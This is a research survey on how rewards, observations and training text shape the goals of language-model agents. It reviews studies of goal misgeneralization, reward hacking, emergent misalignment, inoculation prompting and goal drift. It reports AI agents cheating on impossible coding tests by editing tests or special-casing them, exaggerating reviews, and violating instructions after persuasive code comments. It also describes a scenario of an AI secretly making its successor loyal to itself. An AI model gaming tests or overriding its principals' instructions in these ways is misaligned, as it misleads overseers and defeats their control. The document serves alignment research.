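| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 368 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | Any number | 10 |

A million loosely related features are almost all gone after 20 episodes, while a thousand close ones mostly outlast several hundred. To get down to about one survivor takes

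N ≈ ln F / (1 − q)

episodes when q is close to 1. With q = 0.999, a thousand features take about 6,900 episodes and a million take about 13,800. So a thousand times as many features only doubles the training needed. By contrast, if the thousand features fail to match in one episode out of 10,000 instead of one out of 1,000, the training needed goes up tenfold. The sheer number of proxies in a rich environment therefore matters much less than how rarely the closest ones come apart from the reward.

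The same calculation applies to episode length. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 features, and each feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance per turn of differing from the intended goal in a way that changes the final score. With 16-turn episodes, there are 16,000 features, and eliminating all but one takes about 6,050 episodes, or 97,000 turns. With 1,000-turn episodes, there are a million features, but eliminating all but one takes only about 138 episodes, or 138,000 turns. On these numbers, longer episodes need far fewer scores to eliminate proxies, but somewhat more interaction in total.

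That result depends heavily on the final score reflecting what happened at each turn. If the hidden tests in the billing example never check refunds, an agent can encounter a thousand refunds and get them all wrong without lowering its score.

The formula also makes two assumptions that are probably too favourable. First, it treats training episodes as independent, but tasks from one source share the same quirks. If all the repositories come from projects with good visible tests, "12 passed" will match the reward in nearly every one of them, however many repositories the developers add. Second, the formula removes a feature after a single mismatch, while gradient descent only makes the corresponding behaviour somewhat less likely.

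### How often goals have to come apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without the second assumption. It calls a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal there. Suppose a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops at a policy that is only within some margin ε of the best, so if α is no larger than ε, training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy.

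For example, if training gets within 2 per cent of the best possible score and only 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the true goal may still score within that margin. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but how likely it is depends on the inductive bias.

The tests used three small grid environments. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, a mouse kept going to the corner of its maze unless about 10 per cent or more of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a version of keys and chests, the goal and its proxy also had to differ in about 10 per cent of levels. In the third task, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 per cent was enough.

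By the survival formula, only about one of a thousand proxies that each fail in 1 per cent of episodes should remain after 690 episodes. Yet the corner proxy persisted at that failure rate, even though the training program kept generating new levels. Going to the corner still led to reward in the other 99 per cent of episodes, and the occasional loss was too small to outweigh whatever made the proxy easier to learn. The formula is therefore better read as a count of the goals that the rewards have never contradicted than as a prediction of which goals training removes.

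Developers can make the rare cases appear more often in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that select levels by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and what the agent actually gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select those levels more often. In the corner task, when only 1 per cent of the original levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods they tried produced mice that went for the cheese. The most flexible method, given exact figures for the best achievable reward, remained robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

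The method did much worse when it had to estimate the best achievable reward from the agent's own results. In keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training, because the agent rarely did well enough by chance to reveal how much reward it was missing. This would be a serious obstacle for coding agents, since nobody can calculate the best possible result for most software tasks. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels it selects.

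Even a better reward may not help if no training level separates the two goals. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare attempts at mazes with the cheese in random places. They trained a reward model on its preferences and used it for the last third of a mouse's training, but the mouse still trained on the original mazes, with the cheese near the upper right corner.

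The new reward improved results in 7 of the 10 settings. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the same square during training. The reward model had learned from mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, but the mouse never trained in one. Any attempt that reached the corner also reached the cheese, so the better reward could not favour going to the cheese over going to the corner.

### A better map and the wrong destination

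Training on observations could even make a wrong goal more harmful, just as a better transition model can do harm in Ngo and colleagues' example of a planner with a biased reward model. Suppose the agent that followed its partner round the spheres carries out its plan with probability c and otherwise scores 0. Following a good partner scores +1 and following a bad one scores −1. Increasing c from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the agent's average score in training from 0.5 to 0.9, so training favours the change. With a bad partner, the same change lowers the average from −0.5 to −0.9. In the experiment, the agent did far worse with the bad partner than a random policy did.

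If this carries over to language-model agents, learning to predict the terminal's output would help both an agent that wants correct bills and one that wants to pass the test by any means. The second agent might currently fail because it can't find a way to fool the tests, and better predictions could help it find one. Developers would then see a change in behaviour that looks like a new goal, even though only the agent's skill had changed.

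Ngo and colleagues also expect a wider range of tasks to remove many, but not all, accidental links between rewards and features of the environment. Many real tasks require resources, for instance, so more varied tasks could strengthen a tendency to acquire them. In the survival formula, such a feature has a q close to 1 in every kind of task, so adding new kinds does little to lower it.

### Using observations to find the rival goals

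Observations could be more useful if the agent kept track of several possible goals instead of settling on one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in the video game *CoinRun* with ACE, an algorithm from the company Aligned AI. An agent first learned from ordinary levels, where the coin was on the right. It then explored, without reward, 50 levels where the coin was in random places, and saved the first 50 time steps of each.

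ACE compared these pictures with the rewarded ones and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person looked at an example of each and chose the one for the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on that reward function.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
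| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, aiming for both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.7% |

The unrewarded pictures from the new levels showed that there were two candidate goals, but they contained no evidence about which one the developers wanted. The person's choice supplied one bit of information, which was enough to decide between the two.

The evidence for the method is limited. ACE is proprietary, its developers ran the test themselves, and the final agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It also had access to unrewarded examples of the situation in which it would be tested. A person can easily compare two candidates, but a long coding task might produce hundreds that differ only in rare circumstances.

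### When the tests contradict the specification

Coding agents based on language models already face situations where a proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates many such situations by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In the simplest version, a test that expected 2 is changed to expect 3. An agent that follows the specification fails such a test, so any pass counts as cheating.

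The agents could read and edit the tests but had been instructed not to modify them, and to stop if a test was flawed. GPT-5, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, still cheated on 76 per cent of one set of tasks based on real software repositories, but on only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles with the same kind of altered test. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote special cases for them, redefined what "equal" meant, or counted calls to a function so that it could return different answers for the same input.

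When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, although the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. The fall in cheating is partly trivial, since an agent is unlikely to match a wrong answer it has never seen, but it illustrates how an observation makes a proxy available. The agents also cheated more when they could submit several times and see which tests had failed. Averaged over the models, this feedback raised success on the original repository tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and cheating on a set of impossible ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

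The wording of the instructions often mattered far more. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92 per cent with a loose prompt to 1 per cent with the strictest one. The models did not differ significantly in how well they solved the original puzzles under these prompts. On the repository tasks, the cheating rate fell only from 66 to 54 per cent, but giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help lowered it further, to 9 per cent. GPT-5's goal therefore depended on its instructions about the task and on whether it had an acceptable alternative, so "passing tests" is too simple a description of that goal.

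*ImpossibleBench* measures how models from 2025 behave after training, but it also shows what could go wrong if similar tasks appeared in training. Variety removes a proxy only if the reward favours the intended goal when the two conflict, and in these tasks, a reward for passing the tests would favour the proxy.

Suppose that a share α of training tasks separates "follow the specification" from "pass the tests", and that the score favours the wrong one in a fraction w of them. If each agent gets 1 when the score favours its goal and 0 otherwise, the average advantage of following the specification is

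α(1 − w) − αw = α(1 − 2w)

With α = 0.04 and w = 0.25, this is +0.02. With w = 0.75, it is −0.02, and adding more tasks of the same kind makes training push harder towards the proxy. In the billing example, hidden tests that catch a special case reduce w. A faulty visible test that also counts towards the score increases w.

More frequent scores would not necessarily solve this, because each step of a special-case repair could look reasonable by itself. *Process reward models* grade the intermediate steps of an attempt as well as its result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and indicates that they improve supervision of steps a grader can check one at a time. The evidence does not show that such grading detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a whole trajectory.

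### The same reward can teach different lessons

Work on *inoculation prompting* suggests that the goals a reward favours depend on what the agent was told beforehand, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, and leave it out afterwards. The model becomes less likely to show the behaviour by default, even though the training examples still contain it.

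*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on models trained to write insecure code. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Describing the model as "a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt changed what it learned from the code. In tests without a special prompt, it very rarely misbehaved on other subjects, but its code was just as insecure as that of models trained without the description.

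One explanation is that the prompt accounts for behaviour that training would otherwise have to account for by changing the model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this mathematically. Let C₀ be a neutral prompt, C₁ a prompt that requests the behaviour, and π₀(y | x, C) the original model's probability of giving response y to task x. The prompt makes the response more likely by

A = log π₀(y | x, C₁) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

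Let q(y | x) be the probability of y given x that the flawed feedback would eventually produce. With the neutral prompt, the reward that training has to explain is log q(y | x) − log π₀(y | x, C₀), up to a constant factor and a term that does not affect the policy. With the other prompt, it is smaller by exactly A.

Suppose the feedback would lead the billing agent to write a special case 80 per cent of the time. The original model does so 10 per cent of the time with a neutral prompt and 70 per cent with a prompt that asks for special cases. Using the second prompt reduces the log ratio left to explain from log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.08 to log(0.8/0.7) ≈ 0.13, which removes most of the pressure to become a model that writes special cases unasked.

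*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as learning a different association between prompts and behaviour. On this account, an agent with a neutral prompt could learn "write special cases", while one with the other prompt could learn "write special cases when asked". Both agents' edits pass the same tests and receive the same reward of 1.

The main experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* used example answers rather than rewards, but developers have since used the technique in reinforcement learning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues used it in production training in 2025 to address *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system. Anthropic's risk reports describe its use in training two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites Wong and colleagues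 (2026), who found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

The protection is also easy to undo. In *Inoculation Prompting*, telling the trained model "You are evil" brought the misbehaviour back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some extent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring a behaviour back if they put the network into an internal state similar to its state during training. That study was correlational and covered two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it fits the view that the behaviour becomes less common by default and can still be triggered.

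The models may be responding less to the meaning of the instruction than the explanation suggests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special marker to label a context where bad behaviour was expected. Prompts that negated the label often still produced the behaviour, as did some that replaced the marker with ordinary English synonyms, though the results varied widely between training runs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites Riché and Warncke's (2026) finding that part of the benefit comes from having any fixed prompt in training. An association with particular words would explain these results better than an understanding of what the developers had permitted.

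These experiments are still relevant to observations, because a tool's output enters the same context as the developers' instructions. The README in the billing repository could describe a programming exercise in which any method of passing the tests is acceptable, or it could describe a system that charges real customers. A special case that passes flawed tests earns the same reward either way, but it is ordinary compliance in the exercise and deception in the real system. If text from the environment works like a prompt, training with the second README would be more likely to teach the agent to deceive. However, the inoculation studies varied the developers' prompts, not what the agent read while it worked.

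## Can observations change an agent's aims without any reward?

A language model uses the same weights to predict other people's text and to produce its own actions. Training it to predict a sentence can therefore make it more likely to write that sentence, or to do what the sentence describes, even without any reward.

Suppose some programmers' diaries contain the line "The test still failed, so I hard-coded the expected value". Learning to predict the diaries makes "hard-coded" more probable after "The test still failed, so I". This also affects the probabilities from which the billing agent draws its next words when it later reaches a similar point in its own reasoning, so it is more likely to write a special case.

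### Learning from a queue

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that nothing like what he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" happens in brains. A person who watches someone else speak learns to predict sounds and images, but she speaks by issuing motor commands, and no simple rule translates the predictions into those commands. Byrnes thinks that people imitate others because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward signals in the brain. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

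In another of Byrnes's examples, a man called Ahmed queues for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that standing in the queue leads to ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. She will join only if she already wants ice cream. Byrnes expects future "brain-like" AI systems to learn from observations in this way and to get their desires from a reward function. If he is right, observations would correct these systems' beliefs but not their goals, almost by design. Nobody has built such a system yet, so this half of the contrast is a forecast.

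Byrnes attributes about 99 per cent of current language models' competent behaviour to imitation of human text. He illustrates this by guessing how likely a model is to get a difficult proof right at each stage of training. The last column converts his guesses to bits.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
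| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

These guesses imply that pretraining supplies 95 per cent of the bits, which is close enough to 99 per cent given that the figures are invented. The last eight bits concern skill rather than goals, but they still matter a great deal because they turn a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time.

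Byrnes's argument about niceness is more relevant to goals. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that would last, niceness that would turn into betrayal if the chance arose, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. If the shares are 30, 3 and 67 per cent, and developers reward niceness until the third kind is gone, 91 per cent of the remaining behaviour is genuinely nice and 9 per cent is treacherous. The ratio between the two kinds of niceness stays at ten to one because they look the same during training. This ratio comes from the text the model learned to predict, in which nice people mostly stay nice.

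If Byrnes is right, text that nobody rewarded can help determine which goal an agent adopts when several goals would earn the same score, which outcome rewards cannot do. He is less optimistic about heavy training on task success, because he expects it to favour treachery. He also acknowledges that his diagram is oversimplified, and nobody has measured the ratio. But several experiments have tested the underlying claim that changing the text changes an agent's behaviour.

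### Documents that describe a cheat

The diary entry is a first-person example of the conduct, and an agent could continue it. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether descriptions of conduct have a similar effect. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and describe the study as preliminary. They had a language model write two sets of documents about Claude, neither of which included a demonstration of reward hacking. One set described a fictional world in which Claude never hacks its reward, and the other described a world in which Claude always does so when it can.

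The researchers took pretrained models and trained them further to predict one of the two sets, containing 92 million and 150 million tokens. Words related to reward hacking were about equally common in both. A difference between the resulting models therefore cannot come just from that vocabulary or from extra training on short synthetic texts.

The models then worked on requests that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing technical review of a phone from its specifications. A separate model judged whether each response met a criterion for reward hacking, such as exaggerating the phone's features, and checked the tested model's private notes for reasoning about how to get reward. The table shows percentages of responses for the two most capable models.

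| Model and measure | Before | After "never hacks" documents | After "always hacks" documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

The pattern did not hold for every model. The "always hacks" documents produced no increase in model L, and the "never hacks" documents produced no decrease in the small model S. Some of the criteria were also so vague that an honest response could meet them.

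The documents may have changed only what the models believed. They made claims about the world as well as about Claude, for example that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit and that reward hacking is always the most efficient way to maximize reward. An agent that already wanted reward would hack more if it came to believe these claims. The XL model's response to the "never hacks" documents looks like a change in belief. It reasoned about reward more often but hacked less, probably because some of those documents claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward.

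That account is less convincing for the "always hacks" documents, since the models had hardly ever reasoned about reward before. But those documents also described Claude as driven to maximize reward, so the models could have learned a supposed fact about the character they were playing. The paired design cannot separate these explanations because the two sets of documents differ in all their claims at once. A better test would train one model only on claims about the environment and another only on claims about Claude's character.

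Further training mostly undid the worst effects. After formatting practice alone, the Haiku model trained on the "always hacks" documents tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent without those documents. More realistic training as an assistant reduced this to about zero, although some smaller differences in flattery and subtle hacking remained.

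The documents could still influence later learning. In another experiment, the researchers first trained the models to be helpful assistants, after which all of them rarely reasoned about reward. They then used reinforcement learning in an environment that accepted both hacks and proper solutions. All the models hacked more, but those that had seen the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. So documents that carried no reward seem to have affected how the models learned to earn the same reward.

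### A pretraining diet of good and bad AIs

Anthropic's researchers added their documents after pretraining, whereas Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining text itself. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion tokens of longer and better material. One model got the ordinary text, and another got a version filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and misbehaving in them for the other.

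The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with an aligned and a misaligned option. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources. The synthetic documents covered these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any training as an assistant.

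| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the better evidence, because a model could do well on the article questions by recalling what happened in thousands of similar stories. On the textbook questions, stories about well-behaved AIs still had a large effect but stories about misbehaving AIs had none, so the evidence that bad examples affect a model beyond the situations they describe is weak.

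The benefit lasted through further training. All four models went through the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

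The result could be explained purely by the model's beliefs, and Tice and colleagues come close to saying so. They say that their questions measure how the model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. A model that has read many stories about trustworthy AIs should predict trustworthy behaviour, just as one that has read many stories about cunning foxes should predict that a fox will be cunning. The experiment does not rule out this explanation. A single choice between two written options also cannot show whether the model would pursue an outcome over many steps. The researchers say that their models are not capable enough to be tested for this, and they could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

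If an agent acts by continuing the text of an AI assistant, its predictions about assistants help determine what it does next, unlike a neutral belief about how Python rounds numbers. Whether such a prediction also gives the agent an aim depends on how consistently it governs the agent's behavior when circumstances change.

### Bad answers on one subject

The evidence on emergent misalignment is stronger in one respect, because the misbehaviour clearly spreads to other subjects. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The model then also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance.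 Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

In another replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code made GPT-4o worse on all six benchmarks. Its score for deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, and its score on a separate alignment benchmark worsened by 13.4. Among the open models in the paper, which came from four families and had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, those that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). But the paper also cites an earlier study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

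The outcome depends partly on what the model was like beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied between questions, and that the network's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training partly predicted the later alignment scores. The training may therefore partly bring out tendencies that pretraining left in the network, and it is less likely that the insecure code creates a new goal from nothing.

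One can also describe emergent misalignment as a change in the model's estimate of who is speaking. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would write flawed code 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 5 per cent, so each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 18. After one example, the probability of malice is

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

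and after two it is about 0.77. A model that then writes what such an assistant would write will give bad answers about medicine and politics too. Gradient descent does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but the example shows how what is formally a belief could change conduct everywhere. Experiments that compare insecure with secure code show that the flaws matter, and not just practice at coding. They do not show whether the flaws changed a preference or an estimate of the assistant's character.

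These results are also difficult to apply to observations because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* computes the loss only on the assistant's answers, not on the users' requests. In a coding agent, those answers would correspond to actions. Emergent misalignment is therefore direct evidence about imitating bad conduct, but only indirect evidence about predicting what the environment returns.

### From prose to tracebacks

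Compiler errors and test logs differ from the texts in these experiments in two ways that probably matter. Python has no character or aims for a network to adopt, and a `NameError` concerns a variable, not how an AI should behave. Terminal output also appears in a part of the context reserved for tools, so a network that learns to predict a traceback there won't necessarily write one in its own turns.

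*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful answers into a model's context, without changing its weights, and tested the model on other questions. Broad misalignment increased when the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. The strength of the effect depended on the model, the content and where the message appeared to come from. Test output normally arrives as evidence to consult, so it should be less likely to spread misconduct than the agent's own earlier actions.

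Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the separation is incomplete. Their documents described Claude, without giving instructions or examples in its own voice, and still changed its conduct. A terminal can display similar text, such as commit messages, code comments, chat between developers and logs left by other agents. A loss on terminal output like ECHO's would train the network on this text too.

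The amount of such text would normally be small. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, behaviour had changed by the first checkpoint, after about 15 million tokens. If an episode contains 5,000 observation tokens, and 1 per cent of them describe how programmers or agents behave, it would take about 300,000 episodes to supply as many. These descriptions would also conflict with each other far more than documents written to teach one set of claims. An effect on goals seems more likely if the training environments share a bias, for instance if most repositories contain special cases written to satisfy tests.

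### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Observations can also redirect an agent during an episode, without any change to its weights. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured *goal drift*, an agent's departure from its instructed goal over time, in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. As it bought and sold shares over many simulated quarters, it received news articles and stakeholder emails with arguments for the other goal, but none directly ordered it to change.

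The main drift score is the fraction of its budget that the agent invested in the right stocks without this pressure, minus the fraction it invested in them with the pressure. An agent that invested 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it would score 0.2. Four models given a simple statement of the goal scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

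The effect of that extra instruction is consistent with the agents' deeper aim staying the same. Suppose an agent wants to do what the fund's leaders want. An angry email from a pension trustee is then evidence about the leaders' wishes, and a loosely worded instruction lets the agent act on that evidence. The stricter instruction gives it much less freedom to do so. Arike and colleagues do not try to rule out such explanations. They treat the agents as though they had goals because this helps to predict behaviour, and make no claims about what happens inside them.

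To investigate what makes drift worse, the researchers had the agent pursue a temporary goal before it had to return to its main one. Replacing the whole first phase with one token, repeated to the same length, usually produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. The researchers also replaced the agent's earlier responses with random sentences. Drift increased with the number of these sentences, apparently because the agents tended to copy the pattern. Most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

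Copying nonsense does not give an agent nonsense as a goal, if a goal is an outcome the agent competently pursues. If copying explains most of the drift, much of the drift may be a habit that the context has made more probable, rather than a new goal or a new belief about what the fund wants.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

Newer models drift less in the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on several models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with profit as the goal. They found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o-mini.

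They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. The Gemini and Claude versions that reasoned before acting usually identified the correct goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal. GPT-4o-mini's messages were only text in the context, but they appeared where the newer model's own past actions would be. This result agrees with *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, where harmful text had a broad effect mainly when it was behaviour for the model to continue.

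Menon and colleagues measure drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in shares that fit the goal, M is the money in the wrong shares, and T is the total budget. With 70 per cent in the right shares and 30 per cent in the wrong ones, the score is 0.3. An agent that invested nothing would score 0.5, although it would not be pursuing the competing goal at all. A moderate score can therefore reflect confusion or inactivity as well as a change of aim.

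Unclear instructions explain part of the result. Some agents said they agreed with the correct goal but did not sell the shares they already held. When Menon and colleagues specified that the requirement to use the whole budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently, so much of its apparent drift was a misunderstanding. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all. This misunderstanding was therefore not the main cause of their behavior, but they may have had other false beliefs about what the instructions meant.

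In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers silently rewrote its instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these two models were unaware of the new goal or chose to ignore it. If they did notice it, they may have taken their own record as better evidence of what the fund wanted. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the version of Claude that reasoned first.

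Drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but a preference for one of the goals or the length of the simulation could also explain the difference.

### Code comments that change a coding agent's mind

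In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) used observations much closer to those in the billing example. Their agents completed 12 programming requests in a small repository, under an instruction that favoured one value over another. For instance, the instruction might require the agent to send raw user records to a data pipeline for accuracy, rather than anonymize them. In half of the experiments, code comments contained arguments against the instruction.

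The comments had the strongest effect when they appealed to privacy or security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to send raw records when there were no such comments, but violated it in nearly every case when there were. When it was told to skip a security check to save time, violations rose from 0 to 100 per cent by the ninth request. A second model checked for violations that the agent had explicitly planned and found the same trend, so the violations were not accidental. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely drifted in the other direction, from privacy or security towards usefulness or convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 was less protective and sometimes gave up anonymization when comments argued that anonymizing reduced accuracy.

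Fixed goals could produce this change, though it may look like the environment has given the agent a new goal. Suppose the agent gives obeying the instruction a value of 1 and avoiding a serious data breach a value of 10. It should disobey once it thinks obeying has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a breach. A comment about auditors who found a critical violation could raise its estimate from 2 to 30 per cent, and the agent would switch from obeying to disobeying without any change in either value.

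Saebo and colleagues' design does not rule out this explanation. Many of their comments stated facts, such as what the legal department had decided or how attackers could extract passwords. The reasons given also differed between the two directions, and a regulator's warning may be a better argument than a colleague's complaint about slow code. The difference between models suggests that each already had its own values, as the researchers conclude. If so, the values from training explain the drift, and the comments only made those values relevant.

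Violations also tended to become more frequent as the episode went on. The accumulating warnings may have strengthened the agent's belief that something was wrong, or the agent may have been copying its own earlier violations. One could separate these explanations by giving a fresh agent all the warnings at once but none of the previous agent's actions. If the fresh agent violated the instruction just as often, the warnings would be enough to explain the change.

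### A new subgoal or a new final aim

Agents adopt new subgoals constantly, and most of this is harmless. At turn 8, the billing agent starts trying to remove a `NameError`, which it had no reason to do at turn 7. This subgoal is only a means to a working function, and the agent should drop it once the error is gone. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which looks for subgoals in the internal states of models that write code, cites Cohen and Levesque's 1990 principle that an agent should pursue a goal until it achieves it or recognizes that it can't, and then drop it.

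A more worrying case is what Arike and colleagues call *intrinsification*, in which an agent adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. They looked for early signs of this in an experiment where the agent had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to minimizing emissions. The agent had to use a tool to find out when the fund had reached that size.

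GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the correct shares after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and drifted only slightly, by failing to sell old ones. Agents were generally worse at selling the shares left over from the temporary goal than at buying the right new ones.

That difference is evidence against a changed final aim. An agent that had come to value profit for its own sake should spend new money on profitable shares as well as keep the old ones. Menon and colleagues saw the same split in their version, where the temporary goal was low emissions and the main goal was profit. Models that had taken over from GPT-4o-mini after a long first phase put each quarter's new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental shares they already had. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions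 required the agents to use the whole budget. This behavior seems more like incomplete execution of the right goal, or an inherited habit, than pursuit of a different goal.

GPT-4o mini is harder to interpret. In a large majority of runs with both a temporary goal and adversarial pressure, when asked at the end which goal it was following, it named one that did not match its instructions. It could have adopted a new aim or formed a false belief about its assignment, and it would have given the same answer either way. The researchers could have helped distinguish the two by quoting the original instruction to the agent. If it had then sold its profitable shares, the simplest explanation would be that it had lost track of its assignment.

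Agents can also fail because they lose track of their progress. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as collecting a certain number of distinct files, with a separate program to confirm each one. Agents often stopped early, submitted duplicates or claimed to have finished when they had not. In one type of task, a controller that kept a list of the remaining work raised success to between 25 and 50 per cent, while the standard controller and one that restricted when the agent could finish completed no tasks. Poor knowledge of progress is therefore a good explanation for much of the failure. Weak motivation could still have played a part, because the controller may also have pushed the agent to continue.

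### When actions shape the next observation

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, and this feedback can make it pursue an unchanged goal more intensely. For example, the billing company might ask an agent to write posts that attract as many readers as possible. In each round, the agent writes a calmer and a more alarming version, sees which gets more clicks, and starts the next round from the winner. If the more alarming version always wins, and each winner is 15 per cent more alarming than the post it was based on, the posts are about four times as alarming after ten rounds (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.0).

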